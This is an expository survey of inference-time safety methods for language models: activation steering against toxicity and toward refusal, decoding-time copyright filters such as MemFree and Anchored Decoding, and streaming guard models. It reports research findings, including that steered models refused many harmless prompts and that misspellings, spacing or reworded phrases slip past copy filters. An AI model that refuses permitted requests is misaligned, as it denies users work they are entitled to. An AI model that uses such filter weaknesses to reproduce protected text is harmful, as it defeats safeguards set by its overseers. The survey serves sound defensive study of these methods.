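Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, derived steering directions from text generated by GPT-2 Large. They generated 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 that Perspective API scored as most toxic, and had GPT-4 rewrite those politely. They then calculated a direction for every attention head from just 20 of the toxic and polite pairs.

On 10,000 prompts, half of them toxic, DeStein cut toxicity probability from 56.7 to 6.1 percent and raised perplexity from 27.3 to 37.8. Generation took 14 percent longer, compared with 246 percent longer for DExperts. DExperts also had a higher perplexity, 74.4, but this comparison may be unfair. On the harmless prompts alone, its perplexity was 67.0, about twice what Liu and colleagues had measured on harmless prompts, although GPT-2's own perplexity was almost the same in both experiments. DExperts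 may have run at a higher strength in the DeStein experiment.

In a smaller test, raising DeStein's strength from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced toxicity probability from 33 to 4 percent, while perplexity rose from 27.0 to 39.4. Raising it to 0.6 reduced toxicity probability by only three more percentage points, to 1 percent, and increased perplexity by 68 percent, to 66.4. Li and colleagues identify a point beyond which the text collapses. They argue that the collapse doesn't matter, because toxicity has by then fallen to 0.030, too low for people to notice, but the rise in perplexity shows that fluency suffers before then.

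A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands, can find directions more selectively. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed profanity and insults through autoencoders for two models, noted which features activated most strongly and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. They then subtracted a toxic feature's direction during generation. At a strength of 1, the amount subtracted equalled the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

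On GPT-2 Small, steering strengths of 2.0 and above brought average toxicity close to zero. But in a fluency check of 250 continuations, GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. A toxicity classifier tends to give incoherent text a low score, so the low scores don't show that the steering worked. Gemma-2-2B, which is about 20 times larger, stayed about as fluent as before, and its average toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5. Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma's size or the different design of its autoencoder made it more robust. Setting a feature to zero, instead of subtracting its direction, did little harm to fluency in either model but also removed less toxicity.

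Control models often lower text quality and add computation together, but the GPT-2 result shows that quality can fall without any increase in computation. Steering requires the same computation at a strength of 0.5, where GPT-2 still produced normal text, as at 2.5, where it produced nonsense. A method that adds almost no computation therefore needs as much quality testing as one that triples the hardware bill.

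Newer and larger models also have a limit. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer only some attention heads, chosen by an estimate of how far each head is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. They multiply the direction by the strength and by the head's usual variation along that direction. These are the results when Llama-3-8B continued toxic sentences from a dataset called ParaDetox, with fluency rated by GPT-4o-mini from 0 to 2:

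| Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.25 | 1.28 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.44 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.88 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 5, perplexity hardly changed, even with 72 heads. At 10, steering 72 heads almost eliminated toxicity, but the fluency rating fell to 0.45, on a scale where 0 means gibberish and 1 means awkward or unclear. Perplexity understated this damage, as it only slightly more than doubled. Mistral-7B tolerated less steering. With 18 heads, raising the strength from 2 to 5 increased its perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8. A strength that is safe for one model can therefore badly degrade another's output, so developers have to find each model's limit by experiment.

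Wang and colleagues give conflicting figures for speed. They report an overhead below 1 percent in one table, but in another, steering doubles the time per input from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds. Adding a few thousand numbers per token can't double the computation, and DeStein steered every attention head with an increase of 14 percent, so most of the extra time probably comes from the software.

### Knowledge, reasoning and harmless requests

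Steering can damage abilities that seem unrelated to its target. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, that was active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They held this feature at a fixed high value while the model answered other prompts. The refusal rates below are for prompts from the WildGuard test set.

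| Safeguard | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

More refusals are an expected side effect of strengthening refusal, but the lower test scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a test question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so at a value of 12 the model had lost three quarters of its advantage over chance.

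The drop in scores doesn't seem specific to safety features, because scores sometimes fell even further when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. With that feature strengthened, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 78.9 to 60.7 percent.

Other experiments found much less harm. DeStein reduced Llama-2-13B's MMLU score from 55.7 to 53.0 percent, the same amount as further training on non-toxic text did. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5 percent. But the same steering made models more vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat their safety training, which knowledge tests don't measure.

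CausalDetox falls in between. At the settings that Wang and colleagues recommend, GSM8K scores fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points across four models. They consider this drop small and take it as evidence that the steered heads are largely separate from those used for reasoning. However, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 51.4 to 46.7 percent, which is about 9 percent fewer correct answers.

Some of the tests suggesting that steering does little harm can't detect whether a model still writes coherently. Goyal and colleagues ran seven language benchmarks at their highest steering strength, and GPT-2's worst result was a drop of about 6 percent, even though it could no longer write a coherent sentence at that strength. These benchmarks typically compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so a model can keep its score after losing the ability to write an answer itself. GPT-2 Small also had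 little knowledge to lose. A more convincing check was to ask Gemma's chat version about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs. The steered model still gave informative answers, with some of the offensive words censored or garbled.

The damage from steering also depends on which tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), an existing method at its best settings broke down on MMLU when the researchers steered every token, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. Steering only the last token of the prompt avoided this. Steering strength and the type of task also make a difference. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering meant to make models reason about the form of an argument and ignore its content. Fluency held up at strengths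 of about 0.4 to 0.6 and worsened markedly from 0.8. Accuracy fell sharply on factual questions but often fell less on formal logic.

### Why one direction carries more than toxicity

Subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another captures every consistent difference between the two sets. If the harmless versions are also longer, more formal or more predictable, the resulting direction will push the model towards those qualities too. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding pairs whose two versions differed greatly in probability, since the direction might otherwise reflect fluency.

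Better pairs can't remove the overlap entirely, because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has about 25,000 features, but each activation has only 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of them can be at right angles to one another. Many features must overlap, and moving an activation along one of them also moves it along others.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how far such effects spread. They steered three models with up to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score every output on 67 behaviours. Although they kept the steering weak enough to avoid degenerate text, steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random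 directions changed scores by about 0.007.

Most of this variation was in how elaborate or terse the answers were. Safety steering could therefore make answers shorter or less thorough while leaving them grammatical, and perplexity would be a poor measure of that loss.

As a precaution, researchers commonly check whether a new direction points the same way as one already known to matter, such as the direction for refusal. Ong and colleagues found that this kind of similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. It also can't explain effects that run in opposite directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Their own method, which needs no trial steering, correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of the major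 cases, so it can help researchers decide what to test but can't replace testing.

### Constant and conditional steering

DeStein steers every text, toxic or not. It raised perplexity by 39 percent on toxic prompts and by the same proportion on harmless ones, where much less text needed correcting. Li and colleagues recommend adding a toxicity classifier to decide when to steer.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* compares three versions of this idea. Constant steering changes every token. Per-input steering changes the whole text if any token activates a toxic feature, and per-token steering changes only the tokens that do. On GPT-2, both conditional versions largely preserved fluency but removed less toxicity than constant steering. On Gemma, they removed nearly as much, although per-input steering at the highest strength noticeably increased the share of incoherent text when applied at one layer.

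Chat models can use the same approach for refusals. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a second direction, the condition vector, to check whether a prompt matches a forbidden category. The system steers towards refusal only if it does, so the model can still answer a question about which countries use the euro. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns to calculate a direction from each prompt, without a separate check, and the result is close to zero for harmless prompts. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer varies the steering strength based on how harmful the input appears.

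Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested conditional steering on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. These traits differ from toxicity, but the steering operation is the same. Their conditional methods measure how far each token's activation lies along the desired direction and leave it unchanged if it is past a threshold. One method moves all other activations to a fixed target. Another moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the threshold, so one just below it hardly changes.

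| Steering | Honesty, out of 100 | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion, out of 100 | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Constant | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Conditional, fixed target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Conditional, proportional | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

In the honesty test, conditional steering towards a fixed target lowered the MMLU score more than constant steering did. Many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell below the honesty threshold, so the system treated them as dishonest and moved their activations a long way. Proportional steering used the same threshold and made the same mistakes, but many of its corrections were small, so the score fell by only about three points. The smaller corrections also restored less honesty.

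Herbster and colleagues also tested the steered model in conversations of up to ten turns. With constant steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 percent by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Repetition and coherence both stayed stable with proportional steering.

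## Copyright experiments: blocking copied text during generation

The LLMSafeGuard tests suggested that copied passages don't necessarily resemble one another as toxic comments often do. A paragraph from a novel is a problem only because it matches someone else's writing, and a reader who has never seen the original can't tell that it was copied. A safeguard against copying therefore needs the protected texts or other evidence of where a passage came from.

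A system that blocks copied text also has to let facts through. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain in *COPYBENCH* (2024) that US copyright protects an author's original expression but generally not facts or ideas. A model may report that Steve Jobs died at 56, but reproducing the news article it learned this from could infringe copyright. Suppressing everything the model learned from the article would therefore remove the fact along with the wording.

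Memorised text is hard to block because the model assigns it a very high probability. If the next word of a passage has a probability of 99 percent, the safeguard must override a nearly certain prediction. The model can also copy text from a document that the system has retrieved and added to the prompt. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested safeguards against both kinds of copying.

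### Refusing listed phrases

Ippolito and colleagues introduced MemFree in 2023. It uses a list of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) taken from protected works. Whenever the model chooses a token, the system checks whether it would complete a listed n-gram. If it would, the system tries the next most probable tokens in order until one passes.

Suppose a protected story contains the sentence "The lamp went out at noon", each word is one token, and n is 4. Once the model has written "The lamp went", the filter blocks "out". The model might write "dark" instead and continue with "at noon". The new sentence contains no four consecutive words from the original but is still nearly the same. In tests by Wei and colleagues, cruder changes also let nearly identical text through the filter, including misspellings, extra spaces and line breaks.

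The choice of n determines how much the filter disturbs other text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested several values of n on the version of Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, without chat training. The model continued passages from 16 novels and wrote biographies of 183 people. Fluency is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the continuations from 1 to 5, and factuality is the share of claims in the biographies that web search results supported.

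| Shortest blocked sequence | Longest copied run, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.7 | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| 10 tokens | 7.6 | 0.51 | 3.92 |
| 5 tokens | 6.6 | 0.45 | 3.80 |
| 3 tokens | 2.6 | 0.37 | 3.18 |

Blocking ten-token sequences hardly affected quality but left much of the copying in place, partly because the list contained only passages that a search had retrieved for the test prompts and could miss the one being copied. MemFree, like LLMSafeGuard, depends on a complete list. Blocking three-token sequences removed most of the copying but also blocked many ordinary phrases, which made the writing much worse.

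### Subtracting the protected passage

Reversed context-aware decoding compares two runs of the same model. One run sees the user's prompt, and the other sees a protected passage that the system has retrieved from a database. Both also see the answer so far. The system then combines their logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit from the prompt − α × logit from the passage

This method resembles the contrastive decoding that ruined answers in *CARE*, but the factor of 1 + α prevents the same collapse. If a suitable word has a logit of 8 in both runs, it keeps that logit at any α. A word with a logit of 8 without the protected text and 12 with it falls to 4 at α = 1. The method therefore penalises words that become more likely when the model can see the protected text.

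Names and dates in the passage become more likely too. Wei and colleagues asked a model questions about protected news articles and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The score was 40.5 both without a safeguard and with reversed context-aware decoding, which was mostly inactive because the system intervenes only when it finds a passage close enough to the prompt. When they made sure the system retrieved the right article every time, the score fell to 5.7, which shows that the method removes facts along with wording when it acts.

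The second run uses the full model, so each token takes about twice the computation. Wei and colleagues measured generation at 0.53 times the normal speed.

### Comparing takedown methods

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark, CoTaEval, to compare ways of stopping an already trained model from reproducing particular works. In the memorisation test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on news articles until it could reproduce them, then gave it the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the original.

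The copyright experiments measure copying with a win rate. Each comparison uses a randomly chosen example, one of eight similarity measures chosen at random, and another randomly chosen method. A method wins if its output is less similar to the original text than the other method's output. A higher win rate therefore means less copying relative to the other methods tested. A win rate of 54 percent means that a method won 54 percent of its comparisons, not that copying fell by 54 percent.

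| Method | Win rate | Facts from protected articles | MMLU | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise in the logits | 28.9% | 3.3 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

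Unlearning is further training intended to remove the effect of selected material on a model. The version in the table reduced similarity the most and did not slow generation, but it lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 4.7 to 2.4.

MemFree did little to reduce copying from memorised articles but more to reduce copying from retrieved ones. With the protected article in the prompt, MemFree raised the win rate from 25.4 to 45.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 15.9 to 62.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. It also lowered the smaller model's score on questions about the protected articles from 53.9 to 47.3, while the score for other articles fell only from 55.8 to 53.9. Blocking an article's wording evidently made it harder for the model to answer questions about that article.

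An instruction not to copy worked surprisingly well on the smaller chat model, mainly because it made the model more likely to refuse. It was less effective on the larger model, where it raised the win rate to only 28.4 percent with retrieved articles. On both models, it sometimes failed completely.

### Suppressing features linked to protected text

In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) steer the model's activations instead of looking up protected text during generation. They ran two collections of text, one copyrighted and one general, through a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they calculated how often its activation was higher on a random copyrighted text than on a random general one, and kept the 1,000 features for which this happened most often. During generation, the system sets any of these features to zero if its activation exceeds a threshold.

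SCOPE had the highest average win rate on CoTaEval's news articles. It reached 71.7 percent on Gemma-2-9B and 70.2 percent on Llama-3-8B, compared with 64.5 and 66.9 percent for the best competing method. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3 to 66.7 percent on Gemma and from 63.5 to 63.1 percent on Llama.

It is less clear that the features represent copyright. Whether a text is protected depends on facts such as who wrote it and when, which its wording may not reveal. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected features correspond to things like character dialogue and plot transitions, which also occur in original stories and old novels. They argue that SCOPE doesn't just suppress a genre, because it barely affected how well the model answered questions about other works from the same sources or summarised them. On Llama-3, however, the score for summaries of other books fell from 25.4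 to 23.5. Summarising a book is also a weak test of whether the model can still write original dialogue.

In another test, amplifying the features lowered the win rate from 8.7 to 4.1 percent, so they influence copying, though they may also influence other things.

### Near access-freeness

A different approach compares the model with one that has never seen the protected work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a "safe" model trained without the work. The model's output may still resemble the work by coincidence, but copyright law allows for this, and two poets who independently write the same poem both own a copyright.

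If the divergence is the largest log ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output, the definition limits copying directly:

probability of copying ≤ 2ᵏ × the safe model's probability of copying

Suppose the safe model would produce a given passage by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With k = 20, the protected model can produce it with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. KL divergence gives a weaker limit because it averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over outputs. Vyas and colleagues obtain a similar bound with KL divergence only if the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

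Training a separate safe model for each protected work would be impractical, so researchers split the training data into two parts and train a model on each. If a work occurs in only one part, the other model isn't trained on it. The researchers then combine the models so that the output can't depend too heavily on either part.

The main objection is that the definition covers one prompt at a time. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a protected passage, someone who tries it 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting the passage at least once. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. It also finds that the guarantee can fail for a single prompt when a user builds that prompt from a work's ideas without using any of its wording.

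The definition also permits copying from the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the safe model would repeat it too, so the divergence is small. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

### Combining two models during generation

CP-Fuse, by Abad and colleagues (2025), applies the idea of split training data token by token. It uses two models of similar ability whose training sets don't overlap. At each step, it chooses the distribution that keeps the larger of the accumulated divergences from the two models as small as possible. If only one model has memorised a passage, the other lowers the probability of reproducing it. However, developers rarely have two such models for the same task.

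TokenSwap, by Prashant and colleagues (2025), pairs a large model with a small one, assuming that small models memorise less. The system uses the small model's probabilities for just over a hundred common words, such as "the", "of" and "because", and the large model's for all other words. A memorised passage usually contains many of these common words, and each gives the system a chance to break the sequence. The word list works only for English, and both models may have memorised a very famous passage.

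Anchored Decoding also combines a large model with a small one, but uses the small one because of its training data. For the small model, He and colleagues trained TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They call TinyComma the safe model and the large model the risky model.

At each step, the system looks for the distribution p that stays as close as possible to the risky model's distribution r, without diverging from the safe model's distribution s by more than a budget k:

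minimise KL(p ‖ r), subject to KL(p ‖ s) ≤ k

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, λ, to divergence from the safe model. At the best solution, a small change in any token's probability brings no further gain. For each token, this means

log(p / r) + λ × log(p / s) = constant

Solving for log p gives

log p = (log r + λ × log s) / (1 + λ) + constant

With w = 1 / (1 + λ), the solution becomes

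p = rʷ × s¹⁻ʷ / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a weighted geometric mean of the two models. At w = 1 the system uses the risky model unchanged, and at w = 0 it uses only the safe model. The formula is a form of the product rule in which the score is s / r and the strength is 1 − w. Most control models use a fixed strength, whereas here the system recalculates it for every token and leaves the risky model alone whenever its distribution is already within the budget.

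Suppose the risky model gives the next word of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99, and the safe model gives it 0.05. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the KL divergence between the models is 2.91, using natural logarithms. With a budget of about 1.5, w is about 0.5 and the memorised word's probability falls to 0.70. It is still the most likely word, but if every word in the passage were like this, the chance of copying 20 in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. With a budget of 3, the system would not intervene.

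### Saving the budget and charging for the prompt

A text of T tokens has a total budget of T × k. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so staying within the running total keeps the whole text near access-free by the average-based measure.

A fixed allowance for each token would waste much of this total, as the two models often agree. The system therefore carries unused budget forward, which He and colleagues call banking. It also subtracts an initial charge, the prefix debt, when the prompt looks like memorised text. The budget for token t is

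max(0, t × k − divergence spent so far − prefix debt)

To calculate the debt, the system takes the logarithm of the ratio of each prompt token's probability under the risky model to its probability under the safe one. It then averages the five largest values, counting any negative ones as zero. Suppose this average is 6 and k is 1.5. The budget is zero for the first four tokens, so they come from the safe model. The fifth token has a budget of 1.5. If it uses only 0.2, the unused 1.3 carries over and the sixth has 2.8.

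He and colleagues introduced the debt because copying tended to begin near the start of a continuation. Removing either the debt or the banking worsened the trade-off between copying and quality.

Banking has a weakness that the tests would not easily reveal. If each of the first 100 tokens of an answer used 0.5 at k = 1.5, the system would have saved 100. Copying a word in the earlier example uses 2.91 and each token adds 1.5, so the savings would be enough to copy about 70 words verbatim. The tests used answers of up to 200 tokens that started in the middle of a protected passage, where the risk of copying comes early. A long conversation that reaches a memorised passage later would be a harder test.

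### How Anchored Decoding compares

He and colleagues measured copying by six kinds of overlap with the original novels. They treated the risky model's scores as 0 percent protection and the safe model's as 100 percent. For each method, they reported the best quality among the settings that closed at least 75 percent of this gap. The table uses Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma as the safe one. The shares of the gap are averages calculated from the six published overlap scores, and the second row for Anchored Decoding shows a stricter setting.

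| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Copying gap closed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky model alone | 0.52 | 4.04 | 0% | 1.0× |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 | 100% | – |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 90% | 1.0× |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | 0.37 | 3.38 | 86% | 2.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 97% | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 93% | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 0.53 | 4.02 | 80% | 1.1× |
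| Anchored Decoding, k = 1.5 | 0.48 | 3.86 | more than 99% | 1.1× |

At k = 5, Anchored Decoding closed most of the copying gap with no measurable loss of quality. The competing methods copied less, so the comparison at k = 5 favors Anchored Decoding. The result at k = 1.5 is stronger evidence, because Anchored Decoding copied less than all of them and still had the highest factuality and fluency.

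The margins are probably too large, though. Reversed context-aware decoding came close to qualifying at a gentler setting, which closed 73 percent of the gap with a factuality of 0.46 and a fluency of 3.73. No one tested the settings between that one and the much more damaging one in the table. In the biography test, the lists for MemFree and reversed context-aware decoding came from Wikipedia, so these methods suppressed the sentences that contained the facts. An operator who listed only protected novels would lose far less factuality. CP-Fuse was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for two models of equal ability, and here it gave a weak model as much weight as a strong one.

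On other tasks, k = 1.5 lowered performance slightly. The share of programming problems solved fell from 50.6 to 48.8 percent, and a score for news summaries fell from 0.156 to 0.139. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

Blocking copied text is more likely to suppress facts about obscure people. A large divergence shows that the risky model has learned something the safe model hasn't, but that could be a line from a novel or a date of birth. At k = 0.5, Anchored Decoding gave Los Angeles as the birthplace of the South Korean singer IU, while at k = 1 it correctly identified her as South Korean. He et al. found that factuality recovered more slowly for rarely mentioned people as the budget rose. A safe model that had learned more facts would reduce the problem, but developers would have to train it on text of known origin.

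### Why 2.6 percent more arithmetic takes 10 percent longer

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion for Llama 3.1 70B. TinyComma adds another 3.6 billion, an increase of 2.6 percent, but generation took about 10 percent longer.

The small model's calculations explain little of the extra time, because the two models ran at the same time on separate processors. Before either could start on the next token, the system had to combine two sets of probabilities for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, search for the right value of w and choose a token. This involves little arithmetic but adds a pause to every step. He and colleagues attribute the extra time to moving and synchronising the data. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap need the same two forward passes but took only 1.3 times as long as the risky model alone, so the way the system combines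 the results matters more than the size of the second model.

The low overhead also depends on both models dividing text into the same tokens. When they don't, He and colleagues combine the models one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time. Generation then took 1.5 times as long as byte-level generation with the risky model alone. The wait before the first byte rose from 0.14 to 3.57 seconds, almost entirely because of the prefix debt. Without the debt, the wait was 0.19 seconds and generation took 1.2 times as long.

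### Copying a story without its words

The methods so far mainly target verbatim or near-verbatim text, but a model can also copy a story's plot and characters. Chen and colleagues built the CopyBench benchmark to measure both. To test literal copying, they give a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and have it continue the passage. They count the continuation as copied if its longest common subsequence score against the novel's next 50 words exceeds 0.8. To test non-literal copying, they give the model an opening based on an event from one of 118 novels and prompt it to write an original story. They count how many other events and named characters from the novel appear in it.

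These are the results for the version of Llama 3 70B without chat training, and for the same model with MemFree or with the developer's chat training:

| Measure | No safeguard | MemFree | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 10.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Stories with many copied events | 6.9% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Stories with many copied characters | 15.6% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| Recall of facts from the novels | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 |

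MemFree almost eliminated literal copying, and its fluency scores matched those of the model without it. It barely changed non-literal copying because retelling a plot doesn't require any of the listed phrases. The small rise in copied events means little, since human annotators rejected about a third of the events the automatic method detected.

Chat training reduced both kinds of copying but also lowered the recall of facts by a quarter. It doesn't always reduce the copying of plots; for example, Mixtral 8x7B's rate of copying events rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent after chat training. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell from 2.0 to 0.4 percent, but the copying of characters rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. A model can therefore look safer on a test of literal copying while reproducing more of the stories.

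MemFree had no effect on factual recall in CopyBench, but it lowered the scores for protected articles in CoTaEval. The form of the answers may explain the difference. CopyBench asks for short phrases, and the correct ones average 2.6 words, so a filter for longer sequences has little to block. The filter can interfere more often with answers that draw on an article's wording.

The threshold for copying also affects how well MemFree appears to work. CopyBench's cutoff of 0.8 catches only near-exact reproduction. He and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 for a similar score and found that blocking ten-token sequences with MemFree reduced the share of continuations above it only from 23.0 to 13.7 percent. The drop was small partly because the list was incomplete, but also because a lower cutoff catches passages in which the model has changed a few words.

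Anchored Decoding can reduce non-literal copying because it limits the risky model's influence on every token, whatever the wording. In a small test based on CopyBench's measure of copied fictional characters, it balanced reduced copying and fluency better than CP-Fuse, TokenSwap or an instruction not to copy. For this test, He and colleagues switched off the prefix debt because it could reduce fluency.

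### Overlap and infringement

To prove copyright infringement in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original expression. Even then, fair use may permit the copying. An overlap score measures only resemblance, so it can't establish infringement by itself, and both Wei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues warn against treating their measures as legal findings.

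A high score does not always indicate improper copying, since the matching words may be a short quotation in a review, a stock phrase or a bare statement of fact. The amount of text that matters also varies with the work, because 12 consecutive words could be most of a short poem but a tiny part of a novel.

A low score doesn't rule out infringement either. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court explained that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". US courts have since found that borrowing a work's characters or plot can also infringe. A Spanish translation of a novel's first chapter could reproduce every event and line of dialogue, yet score almost zero for overlap with the English original.

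## Tests of guard models that read the output as it is written

A guard model either stops an answer or lets it continue, whereas copyright filters, control models and activation steering change the wording. A guard model therefore lowers quality only by delaying answers or stopping harmless ones. A mistaken stop can harm an answer more than a control model's mistaken change, because the user loses the rest of the answer instead of getting slightly different wording.

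The main design choice is when the guard checks the output. If it reads only the finished answer, it has the full context but detects problems late. If it checks every token, it can stop an answer almost at once, but it has to classify phrases whose meaning isn't clear yet, often hundreds of times per answer. Checking after each sentence gives the guard complete statements to classify and takes far fewer checks than going token by token.

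### Training guards on unfinished text

The easiest way to build a streaming guard is to take one trained on finished answers and run it repeatedly on the text so far. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, show why this works badly. They trained guards of three sizes on finished answers, then tested them on both finished and unfinished ones. They also trained their own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, to judge unfinished text. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each guard flagged:

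| Guard size, in parameters | Ordinary guard, finished answers | Ordinary guard, unfinished answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

When reading unfinished text, the largest ordinary guard flagged 37 percent of harmless answers and 98 percent of harmful ones. In the full dataset, 37 percent of harmless answers and 99 percent of harmful ones were responses to harmful requests, so a guard that ignored the answers and flagged every response to a harmful request would have scored almost the same. The guard may therefore have been reacting to the subject of the request, which the opening of an answer usually reveals.

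The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label for every token. A language model identified the harmful sentences, and a program then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The monitor also learned to predict whether the whole answer was harmful, with a penalty when this prediction disagreed with its predictions for the tokens. It stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens as harmful. As Li and colleagues raised this number towards ten, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84 to 98 percent, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99 to 91 percent.

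On average, the monitor read only 18 percent of a harmful answer before stopping it, but this figure doesn't show whether the harmful part had already begun. The token labels don't reliably show this either. Ant Group's Sing Team inspected them for its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) and found many errors, partly because harm often depends on a whole sentence and its context.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team labeled tokens more carefully for the streaming version of its guard. For each token in a harmful answer, several language models continued the text from that point. The team treated the token as a possible start of the harm if at least 85 percent of the continuations were harmful or controversial. A separate model then had to agree that the text up to that token was already unsafe. This second test matters because a model may write something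 harmful after an innocent opening.

The guard flags an answer only when it judges two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial, which prevents some false alarms from single words. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the Qwen guard that reads finished answers. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the guard flags:

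F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On English answers, the eight-billion-parameter streaming version averaged 81.1 out of 100, and the version that reads finished text averaged 83.9. The team also tested timing on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86 percent of them. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder because reasoning text is long and loosely structured, and the guard detected harm within 128 tokens in only about 67 percent of them.

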